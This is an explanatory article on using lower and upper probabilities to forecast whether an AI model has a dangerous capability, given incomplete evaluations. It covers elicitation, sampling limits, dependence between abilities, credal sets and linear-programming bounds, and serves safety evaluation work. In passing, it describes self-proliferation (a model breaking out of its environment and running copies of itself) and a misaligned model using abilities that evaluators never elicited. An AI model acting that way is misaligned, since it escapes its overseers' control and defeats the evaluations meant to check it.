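# Interval forecasts of dangerous AI capabilities from incomplete evaluations

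## From test results to the probability of a dangerous capability

An interval forecast gives the probability of an event as a range, such as "between 0.05 and 0.3", instead of a single number. Such forecasts suit people who have to judge whether an AI model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, because the tests they rely on leave much of that question unanswered. A wide range means the evidence is limited, and the forecaster can narrow the range only with more evidence or another assumption. The mathematics comes mostly from the theory of imprecise probability, which works with sets of probability distributions rather than one, and from software reliability, a branch of engineering that uses a limited number of tests to estimate how often a program may fail.

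### What evaluators test

In a dangerous-capability evaluation, evaluators give a model tasks that require knowledge or skill with an obvious harmful use, such as exploiting a flaw in a server, and score its performance. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, distinguished these tests from alignment evaluations, which concern a model's propensity to use its capabilities for harm. They listed nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, weapons acquisition, persuasion and self-proliferation, which is a model's ability to break out of its local environment, earn money and run copies of itself. They expected the riskiest cases to combine several capabilities, some of which a human user might supply. Companies and governments now base release decisions partly on such results, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare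 and colleagues, 2026).

A score depends both on the model and on elicitation, the evaluators' effort to draw the capability out. Evaluators can ask once in plain words, or they can refine the prompt, supply software tools, allow many attempts, train the model further on similar tasks (fine-tuning), or build a scaffold, a surrounding program that lets the model plan, run code and correct itself. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which differences in elicitation changed measured capability on certain multi-step tasks much more than differences between model versions did. For this reason, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks evaluators to document their elicitation procedure and the assumptions they use to infer risk from observed behaviour.

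### Capability is one event, harm another

"The model is dangerous" is too vague to have a probability, so this section uses two specific events. The capability event, D, is that a particular model has the complete dangerous capability. Developers' capability thresholds are one way to define it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, sets such a threshold at the point where someone with access to the model could do severe harm much more easily than with existing tools. The risk event, R, is that a specified harm occurs in a specified period, such as attackers using the model to cause more than a billion dollars of damage within a year of its release.

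D can be true while R never happens, because the developer restricts access or because defenders are ready. R can also happen although D is false, if attackers make up for the model's gaps with their own skill. The law of total probability connects the two:

P(R) = P(R | D) × P(D) + P(R | not D) × (1 − P(D))

Here P(R | D) is the probability of the harm given that the model has the capability. An evaluation gives evidence about P(D), but the two conditional probabilities depend on other factors. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) lists the number, capacity and willingness of malicious actors and the preparedness of society. Suppose P(D) is exactly 0.3 and the harm has probability 0.001 without the capability. Then the same test results are consistent with a P(R) of about 0.007 if P(R | D) is 0.02 and about 0.15 if P(R | D) is 0.5.

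Calculations of expected harm have the same difficulty. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, multiply the number of attack attempts per year by the probability that an attempt succeeds and by the harm per success, then scale the result by how the developer releases the model. With their central settings for cyber risk, the developer of a model with advanced attack capability would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access to keep the additional harm below a billion dollars a year. They chose those settings for illustration and did not measure them, so the percentage deserves little weight, but the example shows that expected harm can differ for the same capability, depending on how the model is released.

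Ability is only one of the model's properties that affect the risk. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models, gives separate scores for hazardous knowledge, resistance to harmful requests and the harmfulness of the answers a model does give, because none of these scores determines the others. For example, a model may know hazardous facts but refuse to share them.

Koessler and colleagues nevertheless advise companies to base decisions mainly on capability, because risk estimates are still much less reliable. A forecast of D is therefore useful, as long as readers don't treat it as a forecast of R.

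### Four ways for an evaluation to be partial

An evaluation is partial when it does not determine the probability of the event. The evaluators may have run few trials, left out relevant tasks, failed to elicit the model's full capability, or learned nothing about how success on one test is related to success on another.

The number of trials matters because a model that fails a task on one run may pass on the next. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, called The Last Ones. Anterola and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed all the steps in 2 of 10 runs. The observed success rate is 0.2, but the exact 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from roughly 0.03 to 0.56. AISI acknowledges that its own experiments on computing budgets included enough runs to show that larger budgets help, but too few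 to estimate success rates precisely.

Repeating the tests does not reduce uncertainty about tasks outside the test suite. In 2026 AISI found that its narrow cyber tasks were too short to show how sharply the latest models' reliability would fall on longer tasks. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points to other omissions, such as the tools, users and permissions that a system encounters after release, but notes that such gaps create uncertainty and do not prove that a dangerous hidden capability exists. A missing test is a reason to raise the forecast's upper figure but not its lower one.

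Elicitation can be incomplete simply because evaluators stop too soon. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports the effect of raising the cap on tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes as it works. Models solved about 8% of AISI's narrow cyber tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and none completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million. AISI also estimated the longest task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that a model can finish four times out of five. For one recent model, that length rose from around 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens to around 4 hours at 50 million. If a model's score is still rising when the evaluator stops, the result is a lower bound on what the model can do. On HealthBench, a healthcare benchmark, however, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget.

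Better tests of each ability on its own do not remove uncertainty about how the abilities are linked. Evaluators may learn a lot about whether a model can find software flaws and whether it can write code to exploit them, but still not know whether their remaining doubts about the two have the same source. If both abilities are limited by the same weakness, such as a tendency to lose track of long tasks, the model will probably have both or neither. An end-to-end test partly avoids this problem. AISI designed The Last Ones so that a model must chain different abilities in a single run, but the test has a fixed entry point and covers one simulated network.

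### Lower bounds on capability, but no upper bounds

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) make a more general argument that underlies the trouble with elicitation. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, they hold that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's capabilities but not upper bounds. A model that exploits a class of software flaws in a test can clearly exploit them, whatever else it can do. But this lower bound concerns the tasks in the test. A model that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions should do about as well on further questions from that set, but this doesn't establish how well it would do on the problems attackers face, which come from elsewhere.

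They give two main reasons why a failed test does not rule out a dangerous capability. First, evaluators have no principled way to tell when elicitation is complete, so a later scaffold or round of fine-tuning may turn failure into success. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer-overflow flaws, a common kind of memory error, in the benchmark CyberSecEval 2. With a new scaffold from Google's Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% of them on the first attempt and 100% when it could try repeatedly. The second reason is in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a skill from the material in front of it while it works. A model that has some components of a dangerous capability, or that narrowly fails at all of them, might learn what it lacks during the task.

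Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluations could, in principle, give some grounds for ruling out misuse. Evaluators need only be better than attackers at eliciting what the model can do, and still find no route to harm. This requires advantages that attackers lack, such as the ability to fine-tune the model, and security good enough to prevent theft of the model's weights. They judge that current evaluations do not meet these conditions. Harm from a misaligned model acting on its own is even harder to rule out, because the model might use abilities that no evaluator managed to elicit.

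By October 2026, Mahran could describe the lower-bound view as commonplace in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, which also proves a formal version of it. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, build the asymmetry into a statistical model. They place danger on a single scale and estimate it as the highest level that any test detects. Because tests in their model never detect a level above the true one, the estimate can be too low but never too high. If the tests have a constant sensitivity r per unit of the scale and a system is a distance d beyond a threshold, the probability that testing misses the crossing is e^(−rd), or about 0.37 when r = 0.5 and d = 2.

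Even without a strict upper bound, a failed test lowers the probability that a model has D. The more likely a model with D would have been to pass, the more a failure lowers that probability. The score doesn't include this likelihood of passing, so someone has to assess it separately. A successful test shows that a model has D only if the model demonstrates the whole capability rather than some of its parts.

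### Three abilities and eight joint outcomes

A hypothetical example shows the exact effect of dependence between abilities. A model has capability D if and only if it has three component abilities, A, B and C. After partial testing, the assessors put the probability of A between 0.2 and 0.3, B between 0.3 and 0.4, and C between 0.4 and 0.5. They have not studied whether having one ability makes a model more or less likely to have the others.

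Dividing an AI system into parts is a simplification. Engineers can diagram a power grid as generators, lines and breakers and combine the failure rates of each, but *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) points out that modern AI systems cannot be broken down this way. Where historical data is scarce, the paper recommends coarse bands of likelihood over precise point probabilities.

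Each ability is either present or absent, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 joint outcomes, exactly one of which is true of the model. A probability distribution assigns each outcome a nonnegative probability, and the eight probabilities add up to 1. The table shows three distributions in which the probabilities of A, B and C are the midpoints of their ranges (0.25, 0.35 and 0.45).

| A | B | C | Independent | Nested | Never all three |
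|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 0.0394 | 0.25 | 0 |
| yes | yes | no | 0.0481 | 0 | 0.10 |
| yes | no | yes | 0.0731 | 0 | 0.10 |
| yes | no | no | 0.0894 | 0 | 0.05 |
| no | yes | yes | 0.1181 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| no | yes | no | 0.1444 | 0 | 0.10 |
| no | no | yes | 0.2194 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| no | no | no | 0.2681 | 0.55 | 0.30 |

A completed column is enough to calculate the probability of any event defined by the three abilities, by adding the entries in the rows where the event occurs. The probability of A is the sum of the first four rows, and the probability of D is the top row alone. The model has at least one of the abilities in every row but the last, so the probability of that event is about 0.73, 0.45 or 0.70, depending on the distribution.

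Multiplying the midpoints, 0.25 × 0.35 × 0.45, gives about 0.04, the top entry under "Independent". This assumes, though nobody tested it, that learning a model has A would not change the probability that it has B, and that learning it has both would not change the probability that it has C. Under "Nested", a model with A always has B and a model with B always has C, as might happen if all three depended on one underlying skill. The probability of D is then 0.25, more than six times as high. Under "Never all three" it is 0, yet the pairs in that column look almost independent. A and B, for example, occur together with probability 0.10, compared with 0.0875 under independence. Evaluators who checked the abilities two at a time might therefore not notice that the three never occur together.

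Multiplying the probabilities is valid when each is conditional on the earlier ones. The chain rule, P(D) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B), holds for every distribution. Anterola and colleagues define each phase of their cyberattack model as conditional on success in the earlier phases, although they acknowledge that they neglect correlation between stages. The assessors in the example have no conditional figures. They have a range for B overall, but not for B in a model that already has A.

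Multiplying the ranges does not help either. The lower ends multiply to 0.024 and the upper ends to 0.06, but this interval still assumes independence, and it excludes both the 0 and the 0.25 in the table. Without that assumption, the three assessments are consistent with any probability of D from 0 to 0.3.

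## What a lower and an upper probability say

In the three-ability example, the lower and upper probabilities of D are the two ends of its range. One definition uses sets of probability distributions and another uses the prices of bets, and both give the same values.

### The extremes of a set of distributions

An assessment is a stated bound on a probability, such as "A has a probability of at least 0.2", or on an expectation, the probability-weighted average of a quantity. The credal set contains all the probability distributions that fit the assessments. In the example, it includes the three columns of the table and every other distribution over the eight joint outcomes that keeps the probabilities of A, B and C within their ranges.

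The lower probability of an event, L, is the smallest probability that the event has under any distribution in the credal set. The upper probability, U, is the largest. For the three abilities, L(D) = 0 and U(D) = 0.3.

Under every distribution the probabilities of D and "not D" add up to 1, so the distribution that makes D most probable also makes "not D" least probable. Hence:

U(D) = 1 − L(not D)

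In the example L(not D) is 0.7, so the assessors can say that the probability that the model lacks the capability is at least 0.7. The lower probabilities of D and "not D" add up to 0.7. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) treats the shortfall from 1, here 0.3, as a measure of how much the evidence leaves undecided. With a single distribution the shortfall is always zero.

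An interval from 0 to 1 is vacuous, meaning that it excludes no probability for the event. By the rule above, the event's negation has the same interval. The interval for D starts at 0 but is not vacuous, because it excludes every probability above 0.3.

A pair of bounds contains less information than the credal set it comes from. Someone who knows nothing about a coin has the interval from 0 to 1 for both heads and tails. Under every distribution in their credal set, the two probabilities add up to 1, and heads on the first toss is at least as probable as heads on both of the first two tosses, but the intervals alone don't imply either fact.

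### The prices of a ticket

Peter Walley, whose 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* popularized the field's name, defined the two numbers through bets on a ticket that pays 1 if the model has D and nothing if it does not. The lower probability is the highest price at which a person would buy the ticket, and the upper probability is the lowest price at which they would sell it. Miranda's *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions* specifies that the prices are in units of utility, so each additional unit is worth the same to the person. It also treats the lower probability as a limit. The person would buy at every price below it, but the definition does not specify whether they would buy at exactly that price.

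The two definitions agree if the person accepts exactly those trades that have a positive expected gain under every distribution in their credal set. Buying the ticket at price x has an expected gain of P(D) − x, which is positive under every distribution only if x is below L(D), the smallest P(D). Selling it at price y has an expected gain of y − P(D), which is positive under every distribution only if y is above U(D), the largest P(D). The assessors in the example would therefore pay nothing for a ticket on D, would sell one for anything above 0.3, and would do neither at prices in between.

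One can also start from the prices and collect all the distributions under which no accepted trade has an expected loss. Miranda treats the prices and the set as equivalent descriptions under two conditions. The prices must be coherent, meaning that each one equals the expected payoff under some distribution in the set, and the set must include its own limits and every weighted average of its members.

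The same reasoning applies to quantities with more than two possible values. In Miranda's example, a game-show contestant draws a ball from an urn and wins 10,000 euros if it is green, 5,000 if it is red and nothing if it is black. A contestant who knows there are no black balls, but knows nothing about the mix of green and red, should pay up to 5,000 euros to play and sell the unseen prize only for more than 10,000. If p is the probability of green, the expected prize is 5,000 + 5,000p, which rises from 5,000 to 10,000 as p goes from 0 to 1.

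Prices also explain why the bounds for D determine those for "not D". A person who sells a ticket on D for 0.3 loses 0.7 if D is true and gains 0.3 if it is false. Buying a ticket on "not D" for 0.7 has the same results, so anyone willing to make one trade should be willing to make the other.

Bruno de Finetti, the Italian mathematician who based probability on betting, asked for one price at which a person would take either side of a bet. The statistician C. A. B. Smith proposed separate buying and selling prices in 1961, as Vicig and Seidenfeld (2011) recount in *Bruno de Finetti and Imprecision*. As the tutorial *A gentle introduction to imprecise probability models* illustrates, a person with one price has to choose between buying and selling at practically any price on offer. Someone who gives D a probability of exactly 0.15 must be ready to buy a bet on D at 0.14 and to sell one at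 0.16. Someone whose interval includes both prices may decline both bets. The bets are imaginary, but they define what a person commits to by stating a probability.

### Two coins and five kinds of interval

A forecaster who must give a single probability of heads will probably answer 0.5 both for a coin known to be fair and for an untossed coin that could have any bias. The philosopher James M. Joyce argues that giving the same answer hides a difference in the weight of evidence. The evidence is evenly balanced between heads and tails for both coins, but there is hardly any evidence for the second. With lower and upper probabilities, the forecaster can express this difference by giving 0.5 to 0.5 for the fair coin and the vacuous interval, 0 to 1, for the other.

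The coins also help distinguish lower and upper probabilities from other ranges that are written the same way. The table gives each range before anyone tosses either coin.

| Range | Coin known to be fair | Coin of unknown bias |
|---|---|---|
| Lower and upper probability of heads | 0.5 to 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
| 95% confidence interval for the rate of heads | none without tosses | none without tosses |
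| 95% credible interval for the rate of heads | 0.5 to 0.5 | 0.025 to 0.975, if all rates are equally likely |
| Spread of opinion among experts who treat both sides alike | 0.5 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.5 |
| Dempster-Shafer belief and plausibility of heads | 0.5 to 0.5 | 0 to 1 |

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true rate at least 95% of the time over many repetitions. GPT-5.5's two successes in ten runs give an interval of 0.03 to 0.56, and two heads in ten tosses of either coin would give the same interval. But someone who knows a coin is fair would still give heads a probability of exactly 0.5 on the next toss. A confidence interval also widens if the statistician chooses a confidence level of 99% instead of 95%, whereas lower and upper probabilities have no such level.

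A 95% credible interval is a range that contains 95% of the forecaster's probability distribution over the possible rates of heads. The probability of heads on the next toss is the average of these rates, weighted by that distribution. For the coin of unknown bias this average is exactly 0.5, so the forecaster would trade tickets on it at the same price as tickets on the fair coin, even though the interval is wide. Some people who write "30–50%" mean something similar. They expect their estimate to land in that range after more thought, but they may still have one exact probability today.

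A spread of expert opinions measures disagreement. Experts who reason from the symmetry of heads and tails will all say 0.5 for the coin of unknown bias, so the spread is zero even though none of them knows anything about the bias. A forecaster can build a credal set from the experts' distributions, but this assumes that no reasonable distribution lies outside their range.

Dempster-Shafer theory comes closest. Its "belief" in an event is the degree to which the evidence supports it, and the event's "plausibility" is 1 minus the belief in its negation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix*, every belief function gives the lower probabilities of some set of distributions. That is why the coins do not distinguish the two theories. The theories differ in how they combine evidence. Suppose two reports each support D to degree 0.5 and give no support to "not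 D". Dempster's rule, which treats the reports as independent, combines them into a belief of 0.75. In a credal set, two assessments that D has a probability of at least 0.5 leave the lower probability at 0.5.

### The case for imprecision

The main argument for using intervals has three premises:

1. A person's belief in an event should match their evidence.
2. Partial evidence does not single out one probability distribution.
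3. Anyone who states a single probability anyway claims more than their evidence gives.

If all three are true, a forecaster with partial evidence should state the whole range of probabilities that fit it.

People disagree about how closely belief should follow evidence. The philosopher Scott Sturgeon holds that sharp evidence calls for sharp belief and fuzzy evidence for fuzzy belief. In response to his critics, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the argument for imprecise belief needs only the weaker claim that some evidence warrants it. Followers of William James would reject even this, because they hold that people may believe whatever is consistent with their evidence. On their view, a forecaster who picks 0.15 from a range of 0 to 0.3 has done nothing wrong. That may be acceptable for a private opinion, but it is a poor basis for a published forecast, because another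 forecaster with the same evidence could just as properly pick 0.02.

The premise about partial evidence is the most disputed. Some defenders of single probabilities say there is always a best distribution, the most evenly spread one that fits the assessments (the method of maximum entropy). For the three abilities, this method puts A, B and C at the upper ends of their ranges and treats them as independent, which gives D a probability of 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.06. But the independence comes only from the method's convention for filling a gap in the evidence.

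The choice of which quantity to spread probability evenly over can also change the answer. Suppose we know only that a model takes between one and two hours to finish a task. If every time in that range is equally likely, the probability that it finishes within an hour and a half is 0.5. The same range can be described as a speed of between half a task and one task per hour. If every speed is equally likely, the probability is 0.67. Jacob Chandler used this kind of conflict to argue that no single distribution can represent suspended judgement about a quantity. The set of all distributions over the range can, because it is the same set whether one measures time or speed. Jon Williamson, who defends maximum entropy, replies that the choice of description encodes some of the forecaster's evidence. This is sometimes true, but not when the forecaster has no reason to prefer time to speed.

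Mark Kaplan calls the fault in the third premise "false precision". He argues that a person who has to name a number may say 0.8 without having a reason for 0.8. Isaac Levi, whose work from the 1970s onwards made credal sets prominent in philosophy, stressed that people can refuse to name a number without being confused about their own opinions. They may have judged that, on the available evidence, any exact number would be "unwarranted and arbitrary" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Miriam Schoenfield holds instead that evidence always supports one exact probability, and that people may miss it only because their ability to calculate is limited. If she is right, the evaluators' evidence already fixes a probability for D, and they have merely failed to work it out. But it is hard to see what calculation would produce it in the three-ability example, where nobody has investigated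 the missing fact about dependence.

The width of an interval does not reliably measure how much evidence there is, even if there is a sound argument for using intervals. Walley tentatively suggested such a measure, but it fails when evidence conflicts. If two equally reliable witnesses disagree about which way a coin is biased, the forecaster has more evidence than before but may still need a wide interval. In 2010, Roger White drew attention to another difficulty, called dilation, in which an interval widens whatever the result of a test.

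### Averaging the candidate probabilities

Many people trained in statistics object that a range of probabilities is unfinished. A forecaster who is unsure which of several distributions is right, they argue, can give each one a weight and take the average. If the three distributions in the table of joint outcomes are the only candidates and have equal weights, the probability of D is (0.0394 + 0.25 + 0) / 3, or about 0.10.

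The calculation is valid, but its result depends on the weights. If the forecaster gives the "Nested" distribution a weight of 0.8 and each of the others 0.1, the average is about 0.20. Evaluators who have evidence about the weights, perhaps from earlier models in which the same abilities appeared together, should add it as another assessment, which will narrow the interval. Without such evidence, the weights are a guess about dependence, and reporting only the average hides that guess from readers.

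An average can also introduce a dependence that none of the candidates contains. An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy can be applied to two abilities, A and B. One assessor gives each a probability of 1/3, another gives each 2/3, and both regard A and B as independent. Averaging their probabilities gives 1/2 for each ability and 5/18, or about 0.28, for both together, but independence would require 0.25. The example also raises a difficulty for Levi, who required a credal set to contain every weighted average of its members.

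Defenders of intervals also appeal to choices that no average can explain. In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 problem, an urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people prefer a ticket on red to one on blue, but also prefer a ticket on "blue or yellow" to one on "red or yellow". If they are maximising expected winnings, the first preference implies that they consider red more probable than blue, and the second implies the reverse. No single distribution, averaged or not, fits both preferences. Lower probabilities fit both, because they are 1/3 for red and 0 for blue, and 2/3 for "blue or yellow" and 1/3 for "red or yellow".

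This is evidence about how people choose, not about whether they choose well. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein suggest that people are applying a habit from ordinary life, where someone who offers a bet may have rigged it. Some later experiments also found the pattern less common than one would expect from its fame. A simpler and better reply to the averaging objection is that the weights need evidence as much as any other assessment does.

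### A point estimate with its resilience

Another objection is that a forecaster can express the difference between the two coins without intervals, by reporting how resilient each probability is. A probability is resilient if new evidence would change it little. Suppose that a forecaster starts by treating every rate of heads as equally likely. For the untossed coin, a single head moves the probability of heads on the next toss from 0.5 to 0.67. If the other coin has already landed heads 50 times in 100 tosses, one more head moves it only from 0.5 to 0.505. The forecaster could report 0.5 for both coins and add that the next toss could move the first probability by 0.17 but would hardly move the second.

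This is a serious alternative, and for some readers a better one. A developer deciding whether to pay for more tests wants to know how far the results could shift the forecast, and an interval for D does not show that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that resilience cannot justify a preference for betting on the fair coin, because both tickets still have a price of 0.5. A theory that adjusted the price for resilience would depart from standard probability theory as much as intervals do.

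Another, more practical reply is that the figure of 0.67 comes from assuming that every rate is equally likely. A forecaster with no more evidence who assumes that the coin is probably close to fair might move only to 0.52 after the same toss. A statement of resilience can therefore depend on the same kind of unsupported assumption as the point estimate. If the forecaster considers every assumption the evidence allows, the result is again a set of distributions.

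### De Finetti's doubts

De Finetti wrote little about imprecise probability, and most of it was critical. Vicig and Seidenfeld collected his remarks and answered them. In 1931, de Finetti observed that imprecise inputs make the result of a calculation imprecise. If the probability that a doctor will visit a patient is between 0.80 and 0.95, and the probability that the doctor will heal the patient after a visit is between 0.25 and 0.40, then the probability that the doctor both visits and heals the patient is between 0.20 and 0.38. De Finetti thought such ranges were little more informative than a verbal judgement. He was right that they can become too wide to be useful. But using exact inputs without grounds for them would only hide the problem, and knowing that the probability is at most 0.38 may still be enough to make a decision.

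In 1962 de Finetti and the American statistician L. J. Savage tried to show that intervals cost their users money. A vendor offers 100 tickets that each pay 100 euros if event A occurs, one at each whole-euro price from 1 to 100, and another 100 tickets at the same prices that pay if A does not occur. A person who gives A a probability of 0.63 buys the 63 cheapest tickets on A and the 37 cheapest against it. De Finetti and Savage assumed that a person with the interval 0.53 to 0.73 would buy only 53 and 27, because only those tickets look favourable when judged one at a time. The second person ends up with 90 euros less than the first, whether or not A occurs.

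The arithmetic is correct, but Vicig and Seidenfeld reject the assumption about what the person buys. The 20 tickets left behind, ten on A and ten against it, together cost 910 euros and pay 1,000 whatever happens. This package is clearly worth buying, even without a probability for A. A sensible rule for choosing with intervals compares whole combinations of tickets and rejects any that does worse than another in every case. The example therefore counts against judging bets one at a time. Elga later raised a related problem about bets that arrive in sequence in *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*.

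De Finetti and Savage were puzzled that anyone who found one exact number too precise would accept two. The objection has some force, because the evidence rarely fixes the ends of an interval exactly either. One could respond with a set of sets of probabilities, then a set of those, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a pragmatic reason to stop early, which is that a model of belief should be only as complicated as its purpose requires. "At least 0.2" is also a weaker claim than "exactly 0.2", and an assessor who doubts the figure can retreat to "at least 0.15" and still say something true.

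De Finetti's deepest doubt was about what an interval describes. He thought a probability interval was an incomplete report of an opinion that is exact, or would be after enough reflection. Similarly, if a triangle's longest side is 6 and its shortest is 5, its area is between 12 and about 13.6. The area itself is exact, and someone who gives the range has not measured the third side. Levi accepted that some intervals are like this and called them imprecise. He distinguished them from indeterminate probabilities, where the person has considered the matter fully and still has no exact opinion to report.

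The triangle example does not decide between the two views, because a triangle has an area whether or not anyone measures it, while the views disagree about whether an exact opinion about D exists. D itself is not vague on either view, since the model either has the capability or does not. The disagreement matters for choices such as Ellsberg's, which remain unexplained if each person has one exact but unstated distribution. It does not affect the calculation of bounds, because the same assessments lead to the same credal set on either view.

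## Coherence and the bounds that assessments imply

In 1854, George Boole described the object of probability theory as taking the probabilities of some events and using them "to find the probability of some other event connected with them" (quoted in Mundici, 2021, *De Finetti for Mathematics Undergraduates*). Walley, Pelessoni and Vicig, in *Direct Algorithms for Checking Coherence and Making Inferences from Conditional Probability Assessments*, write that Boole recognised that the answer is usually a pair of bounds rather than a single number. Suppose that a program has one flaw with probability 0.3 and another with probability 0.4. The probability that it has at least one flaw is 0.4 if the first occurs only alongside the second, and 0.7 if the two never occur together. If we don't know how the flaws are related, we can say only that the probability is between 0.4 and 0.7. Boole's most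 efficient method gave each joint outcome an unknown probability, wrote the known facts as equations and inequalities, and eliminated the unknowns one at a time.

De Finetti later proved what he called the fundamental theorem of probability. If someone gives exact and consistent probabilities for some events, the possible probabilities of any other event form an interval that includes both its endpoints. There are no gaps because any weighted average of two distributions that fit the assessments also fits them, and shifting the weight from one to the other moves the event's probability through every value in between.

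De Finetti's theorem starts from exact probabilities. *The fundamental theorem of prevision* (Lad, Dickey and Rahman, 1990) turned it into a calculation that also accepts bounds, conditional bounds and orderings such as "A is no more likely than B". ("Prevision" is de Finetti's word for an expectation.) Walley published his general theory of buying and selling prices in 1991.

A football example from Walley and colleagues shows how such assessments work together. Three teams play each other once, and a forecaster gives an exact probability for each of the 27 possible combinations of results. These probabilities don't settle how likely team X is to win the tournament, because in some combinations teams finish level on points and are separated by goals. X certainly wins in combinations with a total probability of 0.325 and could win in combinations with a total of 0.53, so its probability of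 winning lies between those figures. The forecaster then gives a range for X's chances in each of the five undecided combinations. Although the ranges are rough and one is vacuous, they narrow the interval to between 0.40 and 0.49, about half its former width.

### The linear program for three abilities

In the example of the three abilities, let p1 to p8 be the probabilities of the eight joint outcomes, in the order of the earlier table, from "all three" to "none". D occurs only in the first outcome, so its lower probability is the smallest possible p1 and its upper probability the largest, subject to these constraints:

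0.2 ≤ p1 + p2 + p3 + p4 ≤ 0.3 (the range for A)

0.3 ≤ p1 + p2 + p5 + p6 ≤ 0.4 (the range for B)

0.4 ≤ p1 + p3 + p5 + p7 ≤ 0.5 (the range for C)

p1 + p2 + … + p8 = 1, and no p is negative

This is a linear program, which minimizes or maximizes a linear quantity under linear constraints. Standard software solves it, although the number of unknowns doubles with each added ability. The minimum is 0, which the "Never all three" distribution reaches. The maximum is 0.3. One distribution that reaches it assigns probability 0.3 to having all three abilities, 0.1 to only B and C, 0.1 to only C, and 0.5 to none.

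Adding independence, which gives 0.024 to 0.06, would cut the upper probability to a fifth of that maximum.

Suppose the assessors now study the abilities together. After tests that require A and B in the same run, they judge that the model has both with a probability between 0.04 and 0.10. They also judge that, if it has both, it has C with a probability of at least 0.5. The first judgement adds the constraint 0.04 ≤ p1 + p2 ≤ 0.10. The second concerns a ratio, p1 / (p1 + p2), but multiplying out gives a linear constraint:

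p1 ≥ 0.5 × (p1 + p2)

With these two assessments, the interval for D becomes 0.02 to 0.10, still without assuming independence. For each end of the interval, the table gives one distribution that reaches it.

| A | B | C | D as improbable as possible | D as probable as possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| yes | yes | no | 0.02 | 0 |
| yes | no | yes | 0.10 | 0.05 |
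| yes | no | no | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| no | yes | yes | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| no | yes | no | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| no | no | yes | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| no | no | no | 0.26 | 0.30 |

In both columns the probabilities of A, B and C are again the midpoints of their ranges.

The new assessments rule out all three distributions in the earlier table. "Nested" gives A and B together a probability of 0.25, which is too high. "Never all three" makes C impossible for a model with A and B. "Independent" fails because it gives C a probability of only 0.45, whether or not the model has A and B. Independence remains possible only if C has a probability of exactly 0.5, in which case D has a probability between 0.03 and 0.05.

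### A bound that an auditor can check by hand

A reader who doesn't want to trust the software can check the bound using the linear program's dual. *Improved Linear Programming Methods for Checking Avoiding Sure Loss* (Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado, 2018) explains that every linear program has a dual, a second program with the same optimal value. Here the original program searches through probability distributions, while the dual searches through combinations of bets. The best combination is a short proof that the bound is valid.

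To write the dual, express each assessment as a lower bound c on the expectation of some quantity f. An upper bound of 0.3 on A, for example, becomes a lower bound of 0.7 on "not A". The lower probability of D is the largest number α for which there are weights λ1, …, λk, none of them negative, such that

D − α ≥ λ1(f1 − c1) + … + λk(fk − ck) in every joint outcome

Here D is 1 in outcomes where the model has the capability and 0 in the others. The left-hand side is the gain from buying a ticket on D for α, and the right-hand side is the gain from a package of tickets at prices the assessors have already accepted. If the ticket on D gains at least as much as the package in every outcome, anyone willing to buy the package should be willing to pay α for the ticket.

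The package for the lower bound of 0.02 contains two bets. The first is a ticket on C, priced at 0.5 and void unless the model has both A and B. The second is half a ticket on "A and B", where a whole ticket costs 0.04.

| Joint outcome | Ticket on C, void without A and B | Half a ticket on "A and B" | Package | Ticket on D for 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | +0.50 | +0.48 | +0.98 | +0.98 |
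| A and B, not C | −0.50 | +0.48 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Any of the other six | 0 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.02 |

The last two columns are identical, so the assessors have in effect already agreed to pay 0.02 for a ticket on D.

The upper bound on the probability of D is 0.10, because D never occurs without A and B, and "A and B" has a probability of at most 0.10. An auditor can check this without knowing anything about how the abilities depend on each other or how the software works. These assessments don't imply a tighter upper bound, because one distribution in the earlier table gives D a probability of exactly 0.10.

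The weights also show which assessments affect the interval for D. The upper limit on "A and B" has a weight of 1 in the upper bound, so raising that limit from 0.10 to 0.12 would raise the upper probability of D to 0.12. The lower limit on "A and B" has a weight of one half in the lower bound, so raising it from 0.04 to 0.06 would raise the lower probability of D from 0.02 to 0.03. The ranges for A, B and C have a weight of zero, so narrowing any of them would leave the interval for D unchanged. Evidence about C in models that already have A and B would be more useful. If the assessors could set an upper limit of 0.6 on the probability of C given A and B, the upper probability of D would fall to 0.06.

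### Contradictory assessments and loose ones

So far, at least one distribution has satisfied all the assessments. Suppose instead that a second team, working from different tests, puts the probability of "A and B" at 0.35 or more, while the first team still puts the probability of A at 0.3 or less. No distribution satisfies both assessments, because a model cannot have A and B without having A.

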